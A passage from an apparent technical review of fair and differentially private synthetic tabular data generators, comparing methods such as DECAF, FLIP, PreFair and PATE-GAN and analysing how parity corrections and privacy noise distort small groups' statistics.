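where w sets the strength of the guidance. The factor g drops to zero wherever the outcome and the group would pull the record in very different directions. This protects the relationship between the outcome and the other columns, but it may also make the records of B less typical of B.

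The results below are averages over Adult, bank marketing and COMPAS. The parity ratio is the lowest group's rate of positive predictions divided by the highest group's, so 1 means all groups have the same rate. TabSyn is the uncorrected diffusion model described earlier.

| Training data | AUC | Parity ratio | Error in single columns | Error in pairs of columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.891 | 0.46 | – | – |
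| TabSyn | 0.860 | 0.44 | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| TabFairGAN | 0.816 | 0.45 | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Balanced diffusion | 0.847 | 0.68 | 11.9% | 18.3% |

Balanced diffusion came closest to parity except on Adult, where its ratio was 0.54 and TabFairGAN's was 0.55. A ratio of 0.54 means that the classifier still gave women positive predictions at about half the rate of men, even though it had trained on a table designed to have equal rates. Balanced diffusion lost little AUC compared with TabSyn, but its fidelity was much worse. Some of that error is deliberate, because the method changes the groups' shares. That cannot explain most of it, since the error in single columns was still 12.1% on the bank data, where age was the only sensitive attribute.

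### Privacy as distance from real records

Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, add two terms to the loss of a Wasserstein GAN, one for demographic parity and one for privacy. Their model, PF-WGAN, needs only one generator and one discriminator. They define parity as equal positive rates across groups, so a penalty that matches this definition must be lowest when the rates are equal, as the absolute or squared difference between them is. Of the four models they compared, PF-WGAN had the best parity on three of four datasets. By their measure, it protected privacy better than TabFairGAN but less well than ADS-GAN, which was designed for privacy.

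They measure privacy by identifiability, not differential privacy. Identifiability is the share of real people whose nearest synthetic record is closer to them than the nearest other real person is. A low score makes it less likely that the generator has copied people, but it does not guarantee any limit on what an attacker can learn. If a table reports exactly 50 positive cases in B, and an attacker knows the outcomes of all but one of B's 500 members, the attacker can work out the last person's outcome, however far every synthetic record is from that person. Yang and colleagues also measure privacy only by distance from real records.

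Sarmin and colleagues avoid differential privacy because the noise makes the data less useful. *PFGuard* (2024) suggests that a GAN can combine a formal privacy guarantee with a fairness correction. The method, designed mainly for images, builds on PATE-GAN, a differentially private generator. On the Adult dataset at ε = 1, its output was about as fair as that of fair generators without privacy protection, and about as useful as that of private generators without a fairness correction.

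### Removing the group from every column

All the penalties based on a positive rate require the owner to name the outcome in advance. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, point out that people often use a public table for purposes other than the one its owner had in mind. If an owner equalises loan approvals across groups, a model trained on the same table to predict income may still be biased. Hyrup and colleagues therefore aim to make all the other columns, taken together, independent of the sensitive attribute.

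Their generator, FLIP, first trains an encoder that turns each record x into an embedding z, a list of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the record. In a second phase, it changes the encoder and decoder to make the two groups' embeddings alike. The loss is

D(q₀(z | x), q(z | x)) + λ × D′(q(z | x in group 0), q(z | x in group 1)).

Here q₀ is the encoder at the end of the first phase and q is the current one. The first term measures how far the embeddings have moved, and including it limits the damage to the data. The second measures how different the two groups are. After this phase, a diffusion model learns to generate new embeddings.

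For D′, Hyrup and colleagues use minus a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. For each group g, let C_g be a matrix that records how strongly each pair of embedding values varies together. In the version they use, the score is equivalent to

(sum of products of matching entries in C₀ and C₁) ÷ (size of C₀ × size of C₁),

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when the two matrices have the same pattern. Swapping the groups does not change it, so the penalty is unsigned. But a score of 1 does not prove independence. If every embedding value in one group had its sign flipped, C would stay the same, so two groups with opposite average embeddings could still get a perfect score.

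Direct tests of independence are therefore more informative than the loss. Hyrup and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a person's sex from the other columns in Adult, a Dutch census, and survey data from Alabama and Utah. Compared with real data, FLIP at λ = 4 and ε = 3 raised the classifier's error rate by 68% on average, whereas TabFairGAN raised it by 7%. AUC for predicting the usual outcome fell by 10% with FLIP and 5% with TabFairGAN. Removing the privacy noise hardly changed FLIP's averages. On Adult, however, the noise weakened the correction for most individual columns, and FLIP needed a larger λ to compensate.

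FLIP provides differential privacy by adding noise while training the encoder and decoder. Its experiments also show that distance measures barely reflect this guarantee. Changing ε had a negligible effect on identifiability, while increasing λ improved it because the fairness correction moved the synthetic records away from the real ones.

FLIP also trains on equal numbers of records from each group, which causes a privacy problem for small groups. In the running example, a member of B would appear in a training batch 19 times as often as a member of A. Under the privacy bound that Hyrup and colleagues use, the noise has to grow in proportion to how often a person appears. Their scheme can use the same noise level for everyone because it puts a tighter cap on the influence of people who appear more often. The cap for members of B would then be 19 times tighter, which cancels most of the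 extra influence that balanced training was meant to give them.

### What parity does to a small group

Parity changes the smaller group's statistics most. Let w_A and w_B be the two groups' shares of the records, which add up to 1, and let p_A and p_B be their positive rates. The overall rate is p = w_A p_A + w_B p_B. If both groups move to this rate, the shifts are

for B: p − p_B = w_A p_A − (1 − w_B) p_B = w_A × (p_A − p_B)

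for A: p_A − p = (1 − w_A) p_A − w_B p_B = w_B × (p_A − p_B).

The ratio of B's shift to A's is w_A/w_B, so each group's shift is inversely proportional to its share. In the running example, B moves by 0.95 × 20 = 19 points and A by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. Each shift amounts to 95 people.

The same algebra applies to whole distributions. If a generator gives both groups the population's distribution over all the other columns, the TVD within B is w_A times the TVD between the real groups, and the TVD within A is w_B times it. With more than two groups, the shifts weighted by group size still sum to zero, but a small group close to the average will change little.

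Equalising the two groups' rates does not require keeping the overall rate at 29%. A common rate of 20% would move each group by 10 points, but the overall rate would fall to 20%. A common rate of 30% would leave A unchanged and move B by the full 20 points. This last option has the lowest whole-table TVD for group and outcome, at 0.010, compared with 0.019 for a common rate of 29% and 0.10 for 20%. Trading parity against overall fidelity therefore favours a generator that changes the small group's rate much more than the large group's.

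Most of the experiments above used sex as the sensitive attribute, so they provide little evidence about a group as small as B. Women make up about a third of the Adult dataset. Closing its 20-point gap between men and women by setting both to the overall rate would move the women's rate by about 13 points and the men's by about 7.

People who hold this view reply that they consider B's 10% unjust, so changing it is the purpose of the correction. Hyrup and colleagues argue that comparing a corrected table with biased data is a poor test of its quality, because the right comparison is with an unbiased distribution that nobody has. This is a fair answer when the outcome is someone's decision, such as a loan approval, but a much weaker one when the outcome is a fact about people. If 10% of B have diabetes, a table that puts the rate at 29% is wrong, even if the difference between the groups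 has unjust causes.

Even for decisions, the reply does not show that 29% is the right rate. Parity removes the whole gap, including any part that has a legitimate explanation, which is why causal generators such as DECAF are designed to remove only some of it. The correction is also hard to check because there is nothing unbiased to compare it with. Hyrup and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Vero and colleagues warn that the same tools would let someone publish a deliberately misleading table.

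The reply also covers only the outcome, but the correction affects other statistics too. In B, 16% of homeowners and 4% of renters have a positive outcome. No mix of homeowners and renters at those rates can produce an overall rate of 29%, so the relationship between home ownership and outcome must change. A generator could keep B's home ownership at 50% by changing only outcomes. If it draws typical positive and negative members of B in new proportions, as balanced diffusion aims to do, home ownership in B rises from 50% to 56%, because 80% of B's positive cases own homes. In A, it rises only from 50% to 50.1%.

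The published scores give limited evidence about such side effects. Xu and Zhang measured the distance between the real and synthetic distributions for each sex, across all columns including income. The distance was larger with FairGAN than with an ordinary GAN, rising from 0.0166 to 0.0176 for women and from 0.0108 to 0.0111 for men. The larger increase for women, the smaller group, fits the algebra. The increase for women is at least twice the standard deviation across the five synthetic tables, while the increase for men is about one standard deviation. Like other scores over many columns, this distance can hide a large error in one column.

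Vero and colleagues report that when CuTS equalised predictions on Adult, the average age stayed at 37.3 and the age difference between men and women went from 2.3 years to 2.1. A narrow penalty can therefore leave an unrelated difference mostly intact. But the share of records that broke a rule against listing divorced or never-married people as husbands or wives rose from 1.5% to 3.3%.

FLIP is designed to change the other columns. On Adult, it reduced the differences between the sexes in predicted marital status, age and working hours more than the other generators did. It can also produce records of men labelled "wife", because that word reveals a person's sex. Hyrup and colleagues suggest that users could remove such columns beforehand. That would prevent the contradictions, but anyone comparing the ages or working hours of women and men would still need another table.

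## The case for removing only unfair causal paths

A generator that equalises the two groups' rates removes the whole 20-point gap between A and B, whatever caused it. A fourth view is that part of the gap should stay. Suppose members of B get fewer loans partly because they earn less and partly because lenders avoid the districts where they live. Lenders have a good reason to look at income, so a fair table could keep the part of the gap caused by income and remove the part caused by district.

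*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) uses two examples to distinguish fair from unfair causal paths. Education affects who gets a job through the résumé, which employers may legitimately judge. Race affects who gets a loan through the postcode when lenders practise redlining, refusing whole districts as a stand-in for refusing a race. Deleting the race column would leave redlining in place, while full parity would also remove differences that come from legitimate factors. A generator needs a causal graph to tell the two kinds of path apart.

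### DECAF: cutting arrows at sampling time

DECAF is a GAN that generates each record one column at a time, following a causal graph that the user supplies. The columns with an arrow into column Xᵢ are its parents, and the graph splits the distribution of the table into one factor per column:

P(X) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

If group influences income, and both influence the outcome, this becomes P(group) × P(income | group) × P(outcome | group, income). DECAF uses the factors as follows:

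1. Give each column its own small neural network, which takes the values of the column's parents plus random noise and returns a value for the column.
2. Run the networks in causal order, so that every parent has a value before its children need it.
3. Train all the networks together against a Wasserstein critic, using the real data with its unfairness included.
4. To cut the arrow from column j to column i, wait until sampling. Then give network i a substitute value for column j, drawn independently of the rest of the record.

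The record keeps its own value of column j, and only network i receives the substitute. So if the owner cuts the arrow from income to outcome, B's incomes in the finished table are as accurate as before. FairGAN, by contrast, tries to make every column independent of the group. DECAF deals with fairness only in the last step, so one trained model can produce an uncut table and several tables with different cuts.

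### Three rules for choosing the cuts

Van Breugel and colleagues use three definitions of fairness to decide which causal links to remove. Fairness through unawareness removes the direct link between group and outcome. Demographic parity removes the link between the outcome and every column related to the group. Conditional fairness requires a list of admissible columns, which are allowed to carry a group difference. It removes the link between the outcome and any column that is still related to the group among people with the same admissible values.

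In an example graph, group, postcode, income and age each have an arrow into the loan decision. Group also influences postcode and income, but not age. Income has the same role as the résumé, so it is admissible.

| Rule | Arrows into the loan decision that it cuts | Arrows that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | group | postcode, income, age |
| Conditional fairness | group, postcode | income, age |
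| Demographic parity | group, postcode, income | age |

The rules also cover columns that the outcome influences. If the interest rate depends on both the group and the loan decision, a classifier could use the rate to work out the group's effect on the decision, so even unawareness requires cutting an arrow into the interest rate. *Portable Causal Fairness*, which transferred the cuts to ten generators, describes them more narrowly, as cuts on directed paths from group to outcome.

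Cutting the arrow from group to postcode would end redlining only in the synthetic table, where postcode would no longer depend on group. A classifier trained on that table would still learn that some postcodes lead to refusals, and real members of B still live in those postcodes. DECAF therefore cuts the arrow from postcode to loan, and defines a fair table by how a classifier trained on it treats the real population. *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* found the same problem with TabFairGAN, whose tables can have small gaps even when predictions for real people have large ones.

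### When a cut keeps B's 10%

In the running example, 30% of A and 10% of B have a positive outcome. Suppose that 60% of A and 10% of B have a high income. The same two rates can then arise in different ways:

- **Income explains the gap.** In both groups, lenders approve 46% of people with a high income and 6% of the rest.
- **Treatment explains the gap.** Lenders ignore income and approve 30% of A and 10% of B.
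- **Both contribute.** In A, lenders approve 40% of people with a high income and 15% of the rest. In B, they approve 28% and 8%.

The table shows the positive rates after each cut, using substitute values drawn from the column's overall distribution. Conditional fairness makes the same cut as unawareness when there is no postcode column and income is admissible.

| Cause of the gap | No cut | Unawareness or conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
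|---|---|---|---|
| Income | B 10%, A 30% | B 10%, A 30% | both 29% |
| Treatment | B 10%, A 30% | both 29% | both 29% |
| Both | B 10%, A 30% | B 17.1%, A 29.5% | both 28.9% |

B keeps its 10% rate only if the whole gap comes from arrows in the causal graph that the owner leaves in place. If the gap comes from how the groups are treated, the outcome network receives a random group label, which is A 95% of the time. B's rate then becomes an average made up mostly of A's rate, 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 10% = 29%.

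Cutting the arrow from group to outcome also changes patterns within B. In the home-ownership example, it gives both groups the pooled rates of 23.6% for homeowners and 34.4% for renters. B's real rates are 16% for homeowners and 4% for renters, so the cut reverses their order. Here, unawareness changes B's statistics as much as parity does, although it sounds like the mildest of the three rules.

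The owner can instead substitute a fixed value, an option Van Breugel and colleagues also consider. This satisfies the fairness rule because a constant is independent of the record. If the outcome network always receives the label A, everyone is treated as A is. In the example where both causes contribute, A then stays at 30% and B rises to 17.5%. If the network always receives the label B, B stays at 10% and A falls to 20%. For an owner who thinks B was wrongly refused, the label A fits that complaint better than a random label does, and it leaves A's statistics unchanged.

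### DECAF on the Adult data

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They measured data quality by precision and recall, then trained a neural network on each table and tested it on real records. The direct effect reported below is how much the network's predictions change when only a person's recorded sex changes. Both the direct effect and the parity gap are in percentage points.

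| Training data | Precision | Recall | AUC | Direct effect of sex | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary Wasserstein GAN | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| FairGAN | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
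| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The cuts reduced overall quality only slightly, and the parity gap shrank with each stricter rule. Only the parity cuts lowered the AUC much, which makes sense because they leave the outcome with few useful predictors. But precision and recall describe the whole table, so they could stay high despite a large error in women's outcomes.

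The unawareness cut removed a surprisingly large share of the parity gap, almost three-quarters, as if most of the gap ran directly from sex to income. But in *Portable Causal Fairness*, the same cut reduced the gap on Adult by at most 2 points in any family of generators, possibly because other columns in Adult contain nearly the same information as sex. A record that lists someone as a wife almost always belongs to a woman, so a network that receives both the relationship and sex columns can put most of the weight on either one. The size of the "direct" path then depends on how training happened to go.

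*[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* gives another reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. Its researchers had incomplete code and had to rewrite or add large sections. They reproduced most of the data-quality results on Adult. Their fairness results showed broadly the same pattern as the originals, but the numbers were not comparable. They could not reproduce a second experiment, in which van Breugel and colleagues added an artificial bias to real data and then removed it, but they had changed the set-up considerably. The ranking of the three rules is therefore better supported than the size of their effects.

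### CFGAN: fairness during training

Two years before DECAF, *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFGAN, a causal GAN for fair data. CFGAN takes the idea of one network per column from *CausalGAN* (2017), which generates images from labels linked by a causal graph. Like FairGAN, it uses a second discriminator for fairness, but CFGAN's compares the outcomes of two interventions.

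An intervention, written do(S = s), sets the sensitive attribute to s for everyone and lets the consequences follow the arrows. The total effect of the group on a positive outcome Y is

P(Y | do(S = A)) − P(Y | do(S = B)).

CFGAN has two generators that share weights and random noise. The first produces ordinary records, and one discriminator compares them with real ones. The second produces outcomes under do(S = A) and do(S = B), and the other discriminator learns to distinguish the two sets. Because the generators share weights, training the second to make these outcomes indistinguishable also changes the records the first produces.

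To target one unfair path, the second generator applies the intervention along that path only. In the loan example, the postcode network would receive first A and then B, while the income network would receive the same reference value both times. Any difference in outcomes must then come through the postcode. Xu, Wu and colleagues also designed a version for counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing the group would not change the outcome for people with given characteristics, such as a particular race and native country.

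CFGAN was tested on Adult, with every column reduced to two values and the paths from sex to income through marital status treated as unfair. The effects below are in percentage points. The χ² distance measures how far the synthetic table is from the real one, so lower is better. The accuracies are for a support vector machine.

| Data | Total effect of sex | Effect through marital status | χ² distance | Accuracy |
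|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.4 | 17.5 | 0 | 81.8% |
| CausalGAN | 17.2 | 15.1 | 14,482 | 81.4% |
| FairGAN | 0.2 | 1.3 | 41,931 | 80.9% |
| CFGAN, total effect | 1.0 | – | 14,566 | 81.3% |
| CFGAN, marital status only | – | 0.3 | 19,724 | 80.4% |

CFGAN removed nearly all of the total effect, and its table was about as close to the real data as that of CausalGAN, which makes no fairness correction. FairGAN's table was almost three times as far from the real one, probably because FairGAN removes information about the group from every column. Removing only the path through marital status moved the table further from the real data than removing the total effect did, so a narrower fairness rule does not guarantee a more faithful table. Xu, Wu and colleagues measured the effects in the generated data, and their results do not show how a classifier trained on those data would treat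 real women.

### PreFair: forbidding pairs before the private fit

Neither CFGAN nor DECAF provides differential privacy. *PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) adds a causal rule to MST, the private generator that measures a tree of column pairs. MST's tree shows which columns are related but not which causes the other, so it has no causal arrows to remove. PreFair therefore restricts which pairs MST can measure.

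Its definition of fairness comes from Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Interventional Fairness*, who wanted a rule that works without a complete causal model. The user lists the sensitive attributes, the outcomes and the admissible columns. Let K be any set of columns that includes all the admissible ones. With the columns in K held fixed, changing a sensitive attribute must not change the outcome:

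P(Y | do(S = A), do(K = k)) = P(Y | do(S = B), do(K = k)).

A tree has exactly one path between any two columns. If every path from a sensitive attribute to an outcome passes through an admissible column, the attribute and the outcome are independent once the admissible columns are known, so data sampled from the tree satisfy the definition.

Pujol and colleagues enforce this by changing one step. Before MST builds its tree, PreFair deletes every pair of columns that joins an outcome to a column that is neither admissible nor another outcome. MST then selects from the remaining pairs as usual, choosing at random but favouring strongly related columns. The deletion depends only on the user's lists, not on the records, so it uses no privacy budget. The user can also list several outcomes, which uses less budget than publishing a separate private table for each.

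The rule deletes more than it has to. If the user gives age no role, PreFair never measures age and income together, even if age has nothing to do with sex. Pujol and colleagues proved that finding the best fair tree is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large tables. Their exhaustive search has to measure every pair of columns with noise, which takes 91 measurements for Adult's 14 columns, while the simple rule needs only 13 private choices. Under privacy noise, the more thorough search produced a worse table, with error on column pairs up to 60% above MST's at ε = 10 on Adult.

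The experiments covered Adult, COMPAS and a larger census table of 299,285 people, with ten synthetic tables for each setting. Results are given as changes from ordinary MST at ε = 1. The conditional gap is the average parity gap among people with the same admissible values.

| Dataset | Error in column pairs (TVD) | Error in correlations | Classifier accuracy | Parity gap | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
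| Adult | +6.0% | +31.6% | −0.2% | −35.6% | −35.2% |
| COMPAS | +19.8% | +3.3% | −13.8% | −33.8% | −50.0% |
| Larger census | +0.8% | +4.3% | −0.4% | −37.5% | −77.5% |

The loss of fidelity was small on the larger census table and substantial on COMPAS, where Pujol and colleagues say the original disparities were greater. They say the extra error on Adult is at most 2%, but their table shows 6% for column pairs. The fairness gains are also uncertain. For COMPAS at the same ε, the median parity gap fell from 25 points to 7.5, a much larger reduction than the 33.8% above. The conditional gap remained, although the definition requires independence given the admissible columns. The guarantee applies to the distribution behind the table, while a classifier is trained on a finite sample and then applied to real people.

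In the running example, PreFair with income as the admissible column measures group with income and income with outcome, but never group with outcome. If income explains the whole gap, B's rate stays at 10%, apart from the noise. If both causes contribute, B's rate becomes 16.8%, compared with 17.1% under DECAF. The rates differ slightly because PreFair pools the actual people at each income level, and B makes up 10.6% of low earners, whereas DECAF's random labels are B only 5% of the time at every level.

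### Objections to relying on a graph

The data alone cannot show that a causal graph is right, because different graphs can fit the same table equally well. DECAF assumes that the graph is correct and that no unrecorded factor influences two of the columns. Suppose that unrecorded family wealth is equally common in both groups and raises both income and the chance of a loan. In A, where most people have a high income, someone with a low income probably comes from a poorer family. In B, where most people have a low income, a low income is weaker evidence of a poor family. Low earners in B would therefore have wealthier families on average than low earners in A. If lenders approved both at the same rate, the graph would show no direct effect of group, even though B was being treated worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some causal effects cannot be worked out from observed data, and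 that in those cases their generator may not match the true causal model.

PreFair needs only a list of admissible columns, which is easier to supply than a graph, but people disagree about which columns belong on it. Xu, Wu and colleagues treat marital status as an unfair route from sex to income. Pujol and colleagues count it as admissible in their worked example, yet leave it off the list in their experiments on Adult. *Portable Causal Fairness* tried three lists for each dataset. On COMPAS, the broadest includes a defendant's prior offences and juvenile record, while the narrowest includes only the seriousness of the current charge. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have longer records for the same behaviour, so prior offences may be a less legitimate factor in predicting reoffending than they seem.

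The small group's statistics depend most on how such disagreements are settled. In the example where both causes contribute, B's rate after the DECAF cuts is 17.1% if income is admissible and 28.9% if it is not. The same choice moves A's rate by only 0.6 points. Someone who believes that B's low incomes result from discrimination will want the 28.9% figure, and no measure of fidelity can determine who is right. Removing only unfair paths at least requires the owner to state the judgement openly, so that others can dispute it, whereas a parity penalty imposes the strictest judgement implicitly.

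The last objection applies to cuts made after training. Suppose DECAF's income network receives both sex and family role, and the owner cuts the arrow from sex. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so most records of wives will reach the network with the substitute value "male". The training data contain almost no male wives, so the network has little basis for its output. The same thing can happen with a small group whenever the data contain few or no members of B with some common value of another column.

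PreFair avoids this by excluding pairs before the fit, so the model never has to handle an unfamiliar combination. The results in *Portable Causal Fairness* fit this explanation. Under conditional fairness, each cut lowered AUC by an average of 0.033 in a causal GAN or diffusion model, compared with 0.014 in a marginals-based generator. The parity gap shrank by about the same amount per cut in both kinds of generator. The comparison is loose because the two kinds used different graphs, so the cuts removed different arrows.

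## What privacy noise does to small groups

Differential privacy adds noise to measurements, and a group with few records usually loses the most accuracy. Some private generators shrink a minority until it almost disappears from the table, while others produce several times too many of its members. Which error occurs depends on where in the procedure the noise is added and how the generator handles impossible values, such as a count of −12 people.

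### The same noise for every count

Suppose a generator measures 20 marginals of the running example's table with a total budget of ε = 1. Each marginal gets ε = 0.05, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 20 and the average error in every cell is 20 people. An error of 20 is 40% of B's 50 positive cases but 0.7% of A's 2,850.

Sampling already makes a small group's statistics uncertain, but the error from privacy noise grows faster than sampling error as the group shrinks. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) compares the two for a rate in a group of n people. Sampling error is proportional to 1/√n, while the noise adds an error of about √2/(εn), where ε is the privacy budget for the count used to calculate the rate. The table shows both errors in percentage points for a rate of 10%, assuming the group's size is known.

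| Group size | Sampling error | Noise, one count at ε = 1 | Noise, 20 marginals sharing ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 57 |

A group one-tenth the size has 3.2 times the sampling error and ten times the privacy noise in its measured rate. For a group of 500, the noise hardly matters when only one count is measured, but with 20 marginals it is four times the sampling error. With 20 marginals, the measured rate for a group of 50 is useless. MST and AIM use normally distributed noise, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, so 20 measurements need about 4.5 times the noise of one instead of 20 times.

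Detailed marginals are especially noisy for small groups. If a marginal divides B's 50 positive cases among ten occupations, each of the ten cells gets its own noise. Adding up the noisy counts gives a total with a standard deviation of 89 people. A generator that also measures the group-by-outcome marginal directly gets a better estimate of the total, but the extra measurement uses some of the privacy budget.

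Counts with Laplace noise are correct on average, but decisions based on them may not be. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of US jurisdictions that must offer voting assistance in a minority language if they meet certain thresholds. Suppose the threshold were 60 people and the noise had a scale of 20. A group of 50 would wrongly qualify 30% of the time, and a group of 70 would wrongly miss out 30% of the time. A group of 2,850 would practically always be classified correctly.

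### Negative counts and phantom people

At the same noise level, an empty cell gets a negative count half the time. B's 50 positive cases get one 4% of the time. PrivBayes sets negative counts to zero and then rescales the rest into a distribution. This makes the counts too high on average, because it removes negative values without lowering the positive ones to compensate. Ko, Ziani and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes*, derive the average gain for a cell with true count N and Laplace noise of scale b:

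average gain = (b/2) × exp(−N/b).

With b = 20, an empty cell gains 10 people on average, a cell of 5 gains 7.8, a cell of 50 gains 0.8, and a cell of 2,850 gains almost none. Marginals over several columns can have hundreds of empty cells, and 200 of them would add about 2,000 nonexistent people to the table.

Suppose half of those empty cells describe members of B, and half of each group's phantom records have a positive outcome. B then grows from 500 people to 1,500, and its positive cases from 50 to 550. After the generator rescales the table to 10,000 records, B's share has risen from 5% to 12.5%, and its positive rate from 10% to 37%. A's positive rate rises only from 30% to 32%. B might well get more than half of the phantom records, because a small group leaves more combinations of values empty.

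Ko and colleagues measured this effect with survey data from Connecticut. They added noise to the count of each race in areas of about 4,000 residents, set negative counts to zero and added up the counts across areas. The true number of Native Americans was 7,571. The noisy total was 7,699 at ε = 1, 10,681 at ε = 0.1 and 42,068 at ε = 0.01. The White total changed by less than 0.3% even at ε = 0.01, the setting with the most noise.

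The paper describes the upward bias in small-group counts as useful for planning surveys. A planner who overestimates the number of Native Americans will interview more of them, which makes the estimates for that group more accurate. But this argument does not apply to synthetic tables, because the ages and incomes of the extra people come from the noise rather than from interviews.

If the total is fixed, any increase in small groups' counts must come from large ones. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) describes this pattern in the US Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm, where small counties tended to get positive errors and large counties negative ones.

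A data owner can avoid publishing phantom groups by suppressing small counts. *SafeTab-P* (2025) documents this approach for a 2020 census release on detailed population groups. Suppression also removes some real groups and leaves the remaining small groups with inflated counts, because they tend to pass the threshold when their noise is positive. For example, if an owner added noise with a scale of 20 and published only counts above 50, B's count of 50 positive cases would be missing half the time and would average 70 when it was published.

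### Noise in the choice of marginals

Private generators also need randomness when they choose which marginals to measure. The usual tool is the exponential mechanism. If one person can change a candidate's score by at most 1, it picks each candidate with probability proportional to

exp(ε × score / 2).

In the home-ownership example, the marginal of group, home ownership and outcome would correct a total count error of 380. Suppose that is its score, 50 other candidates score zero, and the generator uses ε = 0.01 for this choice. The useful marginal gets a weight of e^1.9, or 6.7, and each of the others gets 1, so the generator picks the useful one only 12% of the time. In a table ten times as large with the same proportions, the useful marginal would score 3,800 and the generator would pick it almost every time.

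If the generator never measures this marginal, it may give B's homeowners and renters the pooled positive rates, as in the earlier example. Noise in a count can raise or lower B's statistics, but leaving out the dependence on group moves them towards the majority's. Averaging several synthetic tables would therefore not remove the error if the generator usually missed the dependence. Fitting a separate model to each group avoids this omission, but each model is then fitted to fewer records, so noise affects it more.

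### Clipped gradients and outvoted teachers

Private GANs mostly don't measure counts, so they add noise during training. Each record produces a gradient, a signal for updating the discriminator. To limit each record's influence, the algorithm usually clips these gradients, shortening any that are longer than a fixed cap.

Clipping reduces the influence of the records that the network fits worst. Suppose a batch has 95 members of A with gradients of length 1 and 5 members of B with gradients of length 4. Before clipping, B accounts for 20 of the total length of 115, or 17%. After clipping with a cap of 1, B accounts for 5 of 100, or 5%. The amount of noise depends on the cap and does not shrink when the batch has fewer members of B.

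Fioretto and colleagues review evidence that, in private classifiers, clipping harms groups with large gradients and noise most harms people near the boundary between two predictions. Group size may not be the main cause, since large gaps between groups have appeared even in data that is only slightly unbalanced. One proposed remedy, giving each group its own clipping limit, narrowed the accuracy gap on tabular data, but choosing the limits reveals more about the data and so requires more noise. The survey covers classifiers and lists private synthetic data as a topic for future research.

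PATE-GAN, like PATE-CTGAN, instead adds noise to the votes of several "teacher" discriminators, each trained on a separate part of the real data. A "student" discriminator learns from the noisy votes, and the generator trains only against the student.

With 100 teachers, each would train on 100 of the 10,000 records in the running example. Those 100 would include an average of five members of B and 0.5 positive members of B, so about 61 of the teachers would have no positive member of B. If they all voted that such a record was fake, they would outvote the others even without noise, and the generator would learn not to produce such records. With ten teachers, each would train on about five positive members of B, but noise could more easily change the result of the vote.

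### Three private generators compared

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) ran the most direct test of these mechanisms in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. They compared PrivBayes, which adds Laplace noise to counts, with PATE-GAN and with DP-WGAN, a Wasserstein GAN trained with clipped, noisy updates. For each setting, they trained ten models and drew ten synthetic datasets from each model. They trained a logistic regression on every synthetic dataset and tested it on real records.

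They used four datasets:

- **Adult** and **Texas**, a table of 49,983 hospital discharges, had the full range of budgets, from ε = 0.01 to 100, as well as runs without privacy.
- **Purchases** describes 152,369 customers by whether they bought each of 108 products. The task is to predict which of 20 shopping styles a customer has.
- **MNIST** consists of images of handwritten digits, which have too many dimensions for PrivBayes.

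On Adult and Texas, the researchers also varied the minority's share from 1% to 50%, using sex as the sensitive attribute and giving both sexes a positive rate of 50%. The table summarises the results as privacy became stricter.

| Generator | Minority's share of the synthetic records | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | Rose towards an equal share | Fell more than the majority's |
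| DP-WGAN | Roughly correct above ε = 0.1, erratic below | Fell more, with large swings |
| PATE-GAN | Usually fell, sometimes almost to zero | Fell more than the majority's |

Ganev and colleagues call the levelling in PrivBayes a "Robin Hood" effect and attribute it to setting negative counts to zero. They call the opposite pattern in PATE-GAN a "Matthew" effect, after the Bible verse in which those who have are given more. When the minority made up less than 10% of the real Adult data or 25% of the real Texas data, PATE-GAN generated almost no records for that group, except at ε = 0.01. DP-WGAN became erratic at ε = 0.1 and below because it used up its privacy budget after a few training steps.

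The classifiers did worse for the minority whether its share had grown or shrunk. Ganev and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but it may lie in how the two generators work. The extra minority records from PrivBayes come largely from noise, so they contain little information about how real members' attributes relate to the outcome. PATE-GAN produces too few minority records for the classifier to learn from.

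Classifiers trained on private synthetic data sometimes outperformed private classifiers trained directly on the real records. At privacy budgets below 10, those trained on PATE-GAN's output were more accurate for both sexes. On the Purchases dataset, those trained on PrivBayes data did much better than both the private classifiers and those trained on data from either GAN.

PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and outcome at ε = 0.1 and below, although the researchers had removed any such link from the real data. In another test, with groups defined by age, sex and race together, stricter privacy weakened the link between group and outcome in PrivBayes's tables. An analyst looking for discrimination could therefore find a false gap in PATE-GAN's tables or miss a real one in PrivBayes's.

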